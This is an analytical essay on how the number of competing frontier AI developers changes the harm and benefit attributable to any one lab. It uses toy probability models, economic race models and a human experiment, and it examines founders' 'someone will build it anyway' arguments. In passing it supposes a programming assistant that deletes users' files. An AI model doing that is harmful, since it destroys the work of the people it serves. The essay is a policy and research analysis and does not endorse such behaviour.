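# How a growing field of frontier AI labs shifts the replacement baseline over time

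## What a replacement baseline is and why it moves

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began with the stated aim of making AI safer. The best known are DeepMind (London, 2010), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. People at all three have warned that the technology they work on could do enormous damage. They usually defend building it by arguing that somebody would build it anyway, so careful people had better take part. Checking this defence requires asking what would be different if the lab had never existed, or if it closed tomorrow. The answer depends on which other developers could do the same work, and that list was very different in 2015, 2021 and 2026.

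A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds advanced AI and says that making AI safer is a main reason it exists. Anthropic is a clear example. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it said a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced systems, which it believed required an institution that could work with large models and also put safety first. The label describes a company's stated motive, not whether the company lives up to it.

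The frontier means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a frontier developer is an organisation that can build one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020, but a new model of the same ability would now be years behind.

The replacement baseline for an AI lab is the world that would most likely exist without it, including what other developers would do in its place. For example, if a bus company closes but another runs the same route, passengers wait a little longer instead of having to walk. Arguments about AI labs often ignore such substitutes, as if a lab's customers, engineers and computers would disappear along with it.

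Attributable harm is how much worse the world is with the lab than under the replacement baseline. Suppose a lab releases a model that helps amateurs write malicious software, and a rival was going to release an equally helpful one three months later. The lab's attributable harm is roughly three months of extra attacks, even if criminals go on using its model for years. The figure can be negative, which is what the founders of safety-motivated labs hope for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's founding idea as lowering the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

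Attributable influence is how much the lab changes safety research, industry practice or law, again compared with the replacement baseline. Anthropic has a written policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models become, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. If they took the idea from Anthropic, its influence here is large. In *Two Anthropics*, the commentator Philipp Dubach (2026) points out that all three companies faced similar regulatory pressure and may have arrived at similar documents separately. In that case, much of the resemblance would have appeared without Anthropic, and little of it is attributable to the company.

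### Starting a lab and keeping it open

Whether the founders should have started a lab is a separate question from whether the lab should continue, though people often argue about them as one. Both compare the real world with an imagined one, but the imagined world diverges at the lab's founding in the first case and at the present in the second.

For the decision to found Anthropic, that moment is in 2021. One imagines that the founders never set up the company and follows events from there. By Anthropic's own account, its founding team had earlier led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they would very likely have kept working on AI. Some of them would plausibly have stayed at OpenAI, which might have made OpenAI faster, more cautious, or both. The starting date stays fixed, but later evidence can change estimates of what would have happened without Anthropic.

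The decision to continue is a choice between two futures that diverge today, one in which the lab stays open and one in which it closes. Both include the effects of what the lab has already done, such as the research it published, the habits its rivals copied, and any competitor that entered the field because of it. If the lab closed, many of its resources would go to others. Its engineers would find jobs, probably at other AI companies, and someone else would rent its computers.

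Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a judgement of this second kind, though about a pause rather than a closure. It argues that a pause by one lab alone "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This claim reflects the baseline in 2026, when several capable rivals were close by, and would have been much harder for DeepMind to defend in 2015.

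A lab can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a company might start when nobody else at the frontier takes safety seriously, and develop good methods that its rivals adopt. Ten years later, the rivals might do the same work to the same standard. The founders would still have been right to start the company, but their successors could not give the same reason for continuing it, since its main remaining effect may be to add another competitor.

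The reverse can also happen. Suppose a lab's launch set off a race that would otherwise have started much later. Launching it was a mistake, but its rivals would continue if it closed, and closing it might remove the most careful lab from the field. So a person can consistently believe that founding OpenAI was a mistake and that closing it now would do no good.

Amodei moves quickly from one question to the other in his essay. He explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding, then writes that the company's theory of change is the same today. Dubach thinks the old comparison no longer applies. He argues that between 2021 and 2023 investors paid a premium for Anthropic because they compared it with a world that had no safety-minded lab at the frontier, and that this world is gone because Anthropic is now there. The observation is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should continue,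 which depends on whether the world would still have such a lab if Anthropic left. The original comparison was also less stark than Dubach makes it sound, since OpenAI and DeepMind both employed safety researchers in 2021.

### Who else could have built the leading models

In 2015 there were no general-purpose models in today's sense. *AI and Compute*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the larger models of the mid-2010s as systems that played Atari games and Go. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. DeepMind, by then part of Google, led that work and was almost alone in treating it as a path to general intelligence. The organisations best placed to fill its role were Google Brain (Google's other AI group), Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them had strong researchers and plenty of computers,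 but they worked mostly on images, speech and translation. OpenAI was not announced until December.

When Anthropic's founders set up the firm in 2021, the frontier had moved to large language models, and other organisations were building them too. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) lists Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Google's FLAN among the capable systems of the day, and cites Megatron-Turing NLG, a very large model that Microsoft and Nvidia trained together. OpenAI had GPT-3, and DeepMind built Gopher. Any of these organisations could have trained a model on the scale Anthropic had in mind, whether or not it would have studied the model's dangers in the same way.

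In 2026, several labs are at or near the frontier. When Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, covered Anthropic's June article on pausing, it also named OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and France's Mistral. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, with senior signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are slightly behind. A strict definition of the frontier might include only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but even then a customer who lost access to one could switch to another the same day.

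The baseline can also shift considerably within a year. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun offering Claude to outside users, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between. Releasing Claude in early 2022 would have introduced a new kind of product, but by 2023 people already had similar ones. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company whose rivals are winning customers also has other reasons to release a product. But the reasoning that applies to a whole lab also applies to a single release, because what others have already done changes how much either one adds.

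### Why the baseline is always an estimate

Nobody can observe the world without the lab, so researchers have to estimate what it would look like, and even modest estimates are very uncertain. Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to estimate how far just knowing that GPT-3 existed had sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google. His best guess was six months, with a 90 per cent interval from one month to eighteen. That was a narrow question about one model and two companies. The absence of an entire lab would change hiring, investment, published research and government attention, and each of those would affect the others.

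The baseline also depends on how many labs one removes. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a short speculative story about a world in which nobody prominent ever worried about AI risk and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google Brain, Microsoft and a handful of Chinese labs do most of the work. Progress is slower for years. Then, when computing power is cheaper, the companies discover that larger models work better, and they advance very fast with hardly any attention to safety. None of this is evidence, as the writer admits, but it is a useful counter to the idea, which people tend to assume without argument, that a world without these labs would simply have more time to prepare. It doesn't help much in judging the effect of removing only one of the three, because OpenAI and DeepMind would still exist without Anthropic.

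A single sentence can contain two baselines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the earlier of his two essays, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. In the first case nobody builds it, and in the second a hostile government does. Either could happen if the whole democratic world abstained, but neither looks likely if only one American company did, because its nearest replacement is another American company.

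People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a particular lab's baseline looks like or what to do with it. Most of the disagreement comes from four disputes.

The number of real substitutes for a lab depends on more than money and chips, because a firm may have both and still lack people who know how to train a frontier model. It also depends on what needs replacing. Several companies could take over Anthropic's customers for programming tools, but fewer could take over its research if Anthropic was right in 2023 that serious safety research needs both frontier models and an organisation that puts safety first. The same lab can therefore be much easier to replace as a source of harm than as a source of influence, or the other way round.

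The baseline also depends on how quickly other labs would fill the gap. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Eli Lifland disagrees with Amodei on much else, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he too thinks the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. If both are right, losing one leading lab would delay a given capability by months, but that delay could still matter. Amodei also believes that AI's growing role in its own development has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026, and at that pace capabilities could advance a lot in a few months.

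Critics also ask whether the lab itself drew its substitutes into the field. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) goes further and argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. A competitor that exists only because of the lab doesn't belong in the founding-date baseline, but it does belong in the present-day baseline because it would remain if the lab closed. A lab could therefore truthfully cite such rivals as its reason for continuing, but could not legitimately cite them in defence of its founding.

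The last dispute is moral, over whether substitutes excuse a lab at all. Suppose everyone agreed on the facts, including that a rival would have released the same dangerous model a week later. Some people would conclude that the lab did almost no harm. Others would hold it responsible for all the harm its model did, and would count the rival's readiness against the rival. A better estimate of the baseline would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what a company is responsible for.

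## How one lab's harm and benefit change as developers are added

A simple model shows how quickly substitutes shrink the harm attributable to one lab. Suppose n developers are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and each independently succeeds with probability p. The first such system is safe with probability a, in which case it prevents anyone else from building an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it causes the catastrophe.

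The total risk is the chance that at least one developer succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^n, multiplied by the chance that the first system is unsafe, 1 − a. One more developer changes the outcome only if it succeeds and all the others fail. The n-th developer therefore adds (1 − a)p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the risk, and each developer adds less than the one before.

A participant in an online argument about this kind of reasoning chose p = 0.8 and a = 0.1. These values, like the other inputs to the model below, are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The total risk is 72 per cent with one developer, 86.4 per cent with two and 89.28 per cent with three. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, one twenty-fifth of what it would add if it were alone, even though it does the same work with the same lack of care.

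The reason is overdetermination, which means that an outcome has several causes, each enough alone. In about 90 per cent of cases at least two of the three developers get there, so removing one rarely prevents anything. Each developer can truthfully claim to add just 2.88 points of risk, but these contributions sum to less than nine points of a total of almost 90, so most of the risk can't be attributed to any single developer.

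### When the newcomer is safer

Safety-motivated labs describe themselves as different from other developers. Suppose a newcomer's system would be safe with probability 0.3, compared with 0.1 for each rival's, as before. Each developer still has an 80 per cent chance of building its system, and those that succeed are equally likely to be first.

The newcomer can now both add and remove risk. It adds risk if it builds a dangerous system when every rival would have failed, and removes risk if it beats a less careful rival that would otherwise have been first. With one rival, the added risk is 11.2 points and the reduction is 6.4, so entry raises net risk by 4.8 points. With three rivals, it is very unlikely that all of them would have failed, so the added risk falls to 0.4 points. The reduction is 4.9 points, and entry lowers net risk by 4.4.

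The gain then shrinks again, because a newcomer is less likely to be first when it has more rivals. Its chance is about 25 per cent against three rivals and 14 per cent against six.

Entry may also make everyone else hurry. Suppose that this race pressure costs 3 points of risk per entrant, another invented figure.

| Rivals already present | Risk without the newcomer (%) | Risk with it (%) | Change (points) | Change with a 3-point race cost |
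|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 76.8 | +4.8 | +7.8 |
| 2 | 86.4 | 82.7 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 89.3 | 84.9 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 86.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 86.7 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 90.0 | 87.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 |

With these inputs, a safer lab should enter if it has two to five rivals and stay out if it has one or six. Whether a founder is right to start a lab can therefore depend on the number of competitors, even when the founder's abilities and motives are the same.

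The range itself is unreliable because it depends on the race cost and the newcomer's advantage in safety, and nobody has measured either. If the race cost is 1 point instead of 3, entry lowers the risk with anywhere from two to eighteen rivals, but if it is above 4.4 points, entry never lowers the risk. The safety advantage matters just as much. If the newcomer's chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the largest gain at any number of rivals is 1.9 points, which is less than a 3-point race cost. A founder also has an obvious reason to estimate the lab's own safety as high and the pressure it puts on others as low.

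### Where the assumptions matter

The most important assumption is that only the first system counts. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post about whether rivals could agree to stop, also makes this assumption, stating in a footnote that the first superintelligent AI can defeat or prevent any that come later. A comment under the post considers the alternative, in which an unsafe AI from a developer that lost the race can still cause the catastrophe.

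Under that alternative, any unsafe system is enough to cause disaster, so every developer adds risk, however careful it is. With the same inputs and independent failures, the safer newcomer adds 15.7 points of risk against one rival, 4.4 against two and 1.2 against three. The case for entry in the table therefore depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else from building something dangerous, which is a lot of power to expect of a company. A safer lab might still do good by changing how its rivals behave, but the model leaves out that influence.

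The assumption that developers succeed or fail independently is also doubtful. Frontier developers use similar chips, similar training methods and much of the same published research, so they may tend to reach a dangerous capability together or miss it together. In the extreme case, either all of them reach it or none does. An extra ordinary developer then adds no risk, and the total is 72 per cent whether there is one or ten. A safer newcomer looks better under this assumption, because it never builds something dangerous that nobody else would have built. It lowers the risk by 8 points even with a single rival.

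But shared methods make it harder for one lab to be much safer than the others. If every lab trains its models in the same way, a flaw in that method would affect the careful lab's models too. The gap between 0.3 and 0.1 would then be an overestimate, and the case for entry weakens quickly as the gap shrinks.

When each developer's risk is small, the harms nearly add up, because two developers will hardly ever reach the dangerous point in the same world. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of reaching that point, and still a 10 per cent chance of making its system safe. The first developer adds 0.9 percentage points of risk and the third adds 0.88. A safer newcomer would then need about 250 rivals before its entry lowered the total risk. The presence of other developers is therefore a weak excuse for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. It is strongest for people who think catastrophe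 is almost certain anyway, which is an uncomfortable position for a company that is helping to build the technology.

Many harms from AI, such as fraud, grow with the number of people who use it and don't depend on which lab comes first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing labs' models cause ten serious cases a year for every million users, and a newcomer's model causes five. The newcomer takes 20 million users from its rivals and attracts 5 million people who would not otherwise have used AI. Its users suffer 125 cases a year, but its rivals' models would have caused 200 among the people who switched, so its arrival prevents 75. If its model were no safer than the others, its arrival would add 50 cases, all among the new users. To estimate its effect on harms of this kind, a lab needs to know where its users came from more than how many competitors it has.

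Additional developers can reduce some harms. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned of systemic risk when much of the economy depends on one or a few models, because a fault in one would appear in many places at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about essential institutions that share models, but give no measurements. Another developer reduces this risk only if its model fails in different ways from the others.

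The model also leaves out the staff and computers that a closing lab would free for its rivals. If one of three identical developers closes and the other two stay at p = 0.8, the risk falls by 2.88 points. If the freed resources raise p to 0.85 for each remaining developer, the risk falls by only 1.3 points.

Rivals can replace some or all of a safer lab's benefit if its researchers join them when it closes. In the table, a safer lab with three rivals lowers the total risk by 4.4 points. But if its researchers raise the chance that a rival's system is safe from 0.10 to 0.13, the closure raises the total risk by only 1.4 points. If they raise it to 0.15, the closure slightly lowers the total risk, because three moderately careful labs are less risky than one careful lab and three careless ones. The same reasoning applies when a lab is founded, since its founders could have taken their skills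 to an existing one.

### Whether more rivals make everyone less careful

The 3-point race cost has so far been an unexplained assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute two years before OpenAI was founded, describes the mechanism behind it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI turns out well with probability s and ends in disaster otherwise.

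A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is high, the most able team usually wins whatever precautions it takes.

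In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The reduction also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The team stops reducing safety when the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

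Adding teams reduces the expected harm to each team from its own carelessness, because a team in a large field will probably lose and so will probably never face the consequences of winning carelessly. The gain from a little extra speed doesn't shrink in the same way, so more teams mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

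| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities increases the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it halves from 0.67 to 0.33 as the field grows from two teams to five.

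The safest case is always the one in which no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. The safety ranking of the other two cases can vary, and public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

Extra teams usually raise the danger, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take risks and strong ones don't. If skill also matters a great deal, a disaster requires a weak winner, which can happen only if every team is weak, and that becomes less likely as teams join. At full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. However, at this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only once the danger is already below about 2.5 per cent.

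Frontier companies in 2026 use each other's released models and, by Amodei's account, are only months apart. Their situation is closer to the public case than to the other two, though they can't see what their rivals haven't released. Teams in the model also choose their precautions only once and can't respond to what the others do.

Recent economic models reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether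 or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Adding a lab gives each one more reason to hurry, because it has another rival for the prize and accounts for a smaller share of the common danger. In the paper's worked example, labs use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the model's maximum, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five.

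These are scenario figures, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the chosen speed. In this scenario, the third lab adds 22 points of risk, compared with 2.88 in the model where labs don't react to each other. The fifth adds nothing, because every lab is already going as fast as possible. If that is roughly right, assuming a flat 3 points of risk per entrant greatly understates the risk from early entrants and overstates it for late ones.

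This partly depends on how the danger is divided among labs. In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs share it. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds its own fixed hazard. Labs may then slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

In the same model, if one of three labs adopts the slow pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. When a lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the ratio of the prize to the business each lab keeps whoever wins. Rivals slow down if that ratio is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 0 with two labs, 3 with three and 8 with four. In a larger field, one lab's restraint is therefore more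 likely to make its rivals speed up, unless they are already at full speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a cautious participant. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and a public project that put safety first could have the same effect. A safety-motivated lab might then slow the race by joining it. But it would have to make its commitment believable, which is harder for a private company that needs revenue and investors than for a government project.

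### An experiment on falling behind

All of these results come from assumptions about how rational competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race against one competitor.

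In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. If both players chose safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe, they got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each extra round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

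Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had always chosen unsafe faced that maximum, and one who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half of it.

Participants chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. People were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. A person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either, though the researchers had expected it to.

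The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis done after those predictions failed, and it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That effect was statistically significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with a lead associated with more unsafe play.

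The evidence for imitation is stronger. In the full models, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised a player's odds of switching from safe to unsafe by 80 to 90 per cent. This result still calls for some caution, because the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance in the preregistered type of model.

The experiment gives some reason to think that carelessness spreads between competitors. Every race had exactly two players, so it can't show what adding a competitor does. Nobody outside the race could lose anything either, whereas AI races are worrying because they put outsiders at risk. If labs imitate each other as the players did, a safety-motivated lab might keep its rival careful by staying careful, but its rival would be likely to follow if it became careless.

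### Why competition might not reduce safety

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists several: customers prefer reliable products, a dangerous product damages its maker's reputation, and accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. A company with more competitors has more to fear from disappointed customers, because they can switch more easily.

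These incentives work best when buyers can see the fault and suffer from it themselves. A programming assistant that deletes people's files will lose business to one that doesn't. Buyers are much worse at judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. An extra competitor could therefore improve everyday safety while increasing the risk of a catastrophe.

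The race models also assume that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues doubted that this is always so. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want, and wait until the regulations are clear. If these advantages of coming later are large, there is less reason to trade safety for speed. The race may also have no end, only a continuing effort to stay ahead, and then the pressure would be greatest when the leading companies were close together. Vipra and Korinek, by contrast, thought in 2023 that first-mover advantages were high. They also thought that a concentrated market might let developers take better account of safety risks, which supports the worry about adding more developers.

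A more fundamental objection is that rivals who share a danger may restrain each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* examines whether a country or company would want to build superintelligent AI if its only rival had stopped. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control, W the value of winning, and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Building alone is attractive only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, q must be below 10 per cent. Above that level, each side would rather stop if the other does too. Neither would then gain by cheating, so the problem is whether they can trust each other.

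Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes a risk when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If the risk is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable, and the firms can sustain a pattern in which the leader pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

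Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival can respond. This appears to contradict the older finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to decide how far to reduce them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can use it to check that the other has really slowed down. Real labs choose again with every model, which favours the newer account, as long as they can see what their rivals are doing in private.

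Some theorists reject the idea that shared danger restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk cancels out of each competitor's decision, even with more than two competitors, because all of them suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. The disagreement is about whether one firm's stopping would lead others to stop. A firm faces the same danger whether it races or not if its rival will press on regardless, but if the rival would notice and stop too, the firm has a selfish reason to stop because doing so removes much of the danger.

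In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms will all stop by a certain point if they can see when their rivals stop and know that their rivals are rational. The argument extends to more than two firms. But if news of a stop travels slowly, or if a firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, the race can continue until disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Trust becomes harder to sustain as the field grows. If a lab thinks each rival has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, and the rivals' attitudes are independent, the chance that all of them would stop falls to 59 per cent when there are five rivals.

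## The case that a crowded field makes taking part less harmful

If several rivals will continue anyway, a lab that stays out prevents very little. Leaders of safety-motivated labs have reasoned this way since before OpenAI existed. Emails from a lawsuit and the companies' own publications show them making this argument, first when Google seemed to have almost no competition and later when it had plenty.

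On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Altman's email became public through Musk's lawsuit against him, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

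Altman gave no reason for thinking AI unstoppable, and he didn't claim that a new lab would be more careful. The only advantage he named was that it would not be Google. According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in court that year that Google's co-founder Larry Page had predicted an AI utopia in 2015 and called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk said OpenAI existed because of that remark.

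Anthropic's founding case, as the company set it out in 2023, rests more on research. Anthropic expected rapid progress to continue because developers kept training models with more computing power. It might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but wrote that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It argued that this required building frontier models, because the worst problems might appear only in systems near human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require having one. Anthropic thought renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it.

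The claim that AI is coming anyway is more explicit in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It concedes that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Although the company cites its competitors as a reason for taking part, it still takes "full responsibility" for its own actions.

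Amodei's November 2026 essay connects the argument most directly to the number of developers. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, he writes, "the 'how' matters enormously". A company in such a world can still decide how to build its own AI, even though it can't decide whether the world gets AI at all. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That benefit could plausibly grow with the field, because a larger field will probably contain more careless developers.

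Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI even if this lab abstains.
2. The lab's presence does little to make that AI arrive sooner or to make rivals less careful.
3. The lab is more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place.
4. Building frontier models lets it do safety research, and influence other companies, in ways that outsiders can't.

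Therefore the world is safer if the lab takes part.

None of the people or labs making this argument states it in exactly this form, and they emphasize different parts. Altman's email contains little besides the claim that AI will arrive anyway and a preference about who builds it. In 2023, Anthropic relied mostly on the argument about research access.

### What a larger field adds to the argument

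The more developers there are, the more likely it is that AI will arrive even if a careful lab abstains. If each outside developer has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 per cent with one developer, 88 per cent with three and 98 per cent with six. The real increase is probably less steep, because a shortage of chips or an international ban would hold all of them back at once. But the chance still clearly rises with the number of developers, so someone who doubted in 2015 that AI would arrive anyway has much better reason to believe it now.

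The claim has also become more modest. Altman's was about all of humanity and had no time limit, which makes it hard to refute but leaves open how long the world would have waited if he had not started a lab. DeepMind was nearly alone then, so the wait could have been years. A lab leader in 2026 only has to claim that competitors a few months behind would carry on.

Some critics reject any talk of inevitability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because new technologies develop where the money is and regulation changes where that is. This seems right about the industry as a whole, and lab leaders who ask governments to slow everyone down must agree with at least part of it. But it doesn't address the narrower claim that rivals would continue if one company stopped. Quartz quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei called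 humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", yet by September 2026 he was arguing that companies must slow down. These positions are compatible if powerful AI is certain to arrive but its timing isn't fixed.

If labs can change when powerful AI arrives, though, each has to ask how much earlier its own work makes that date. In his September essay, Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. If so, each month of acceleration does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2023, just when rivals make the arrival of powerful AI look most certain.

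A defender can reply that close rivals limit the acceleration to a few months. This is reasonable if the rivals' speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but in most of the race models it does. Some critics go further and say the labs helped create the rivals they cite.

Anthropic's position would be easier to defend if it had stayed slightly behind the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would do so, releasing only "second-best" models. According to the same charge, the company later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, but did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy. In 2023, Anthropic had published its reason for staying close to the frontier, arguing that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious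 researchers working on systems far behind it. That argument doesn't obviously require being ahead of everyone.

The number of developers doesn't directly affect whether the lab is better than its replacement. If the lab is no safer than its rivals, replacing one of them doesn't lower the risk, however many there are.

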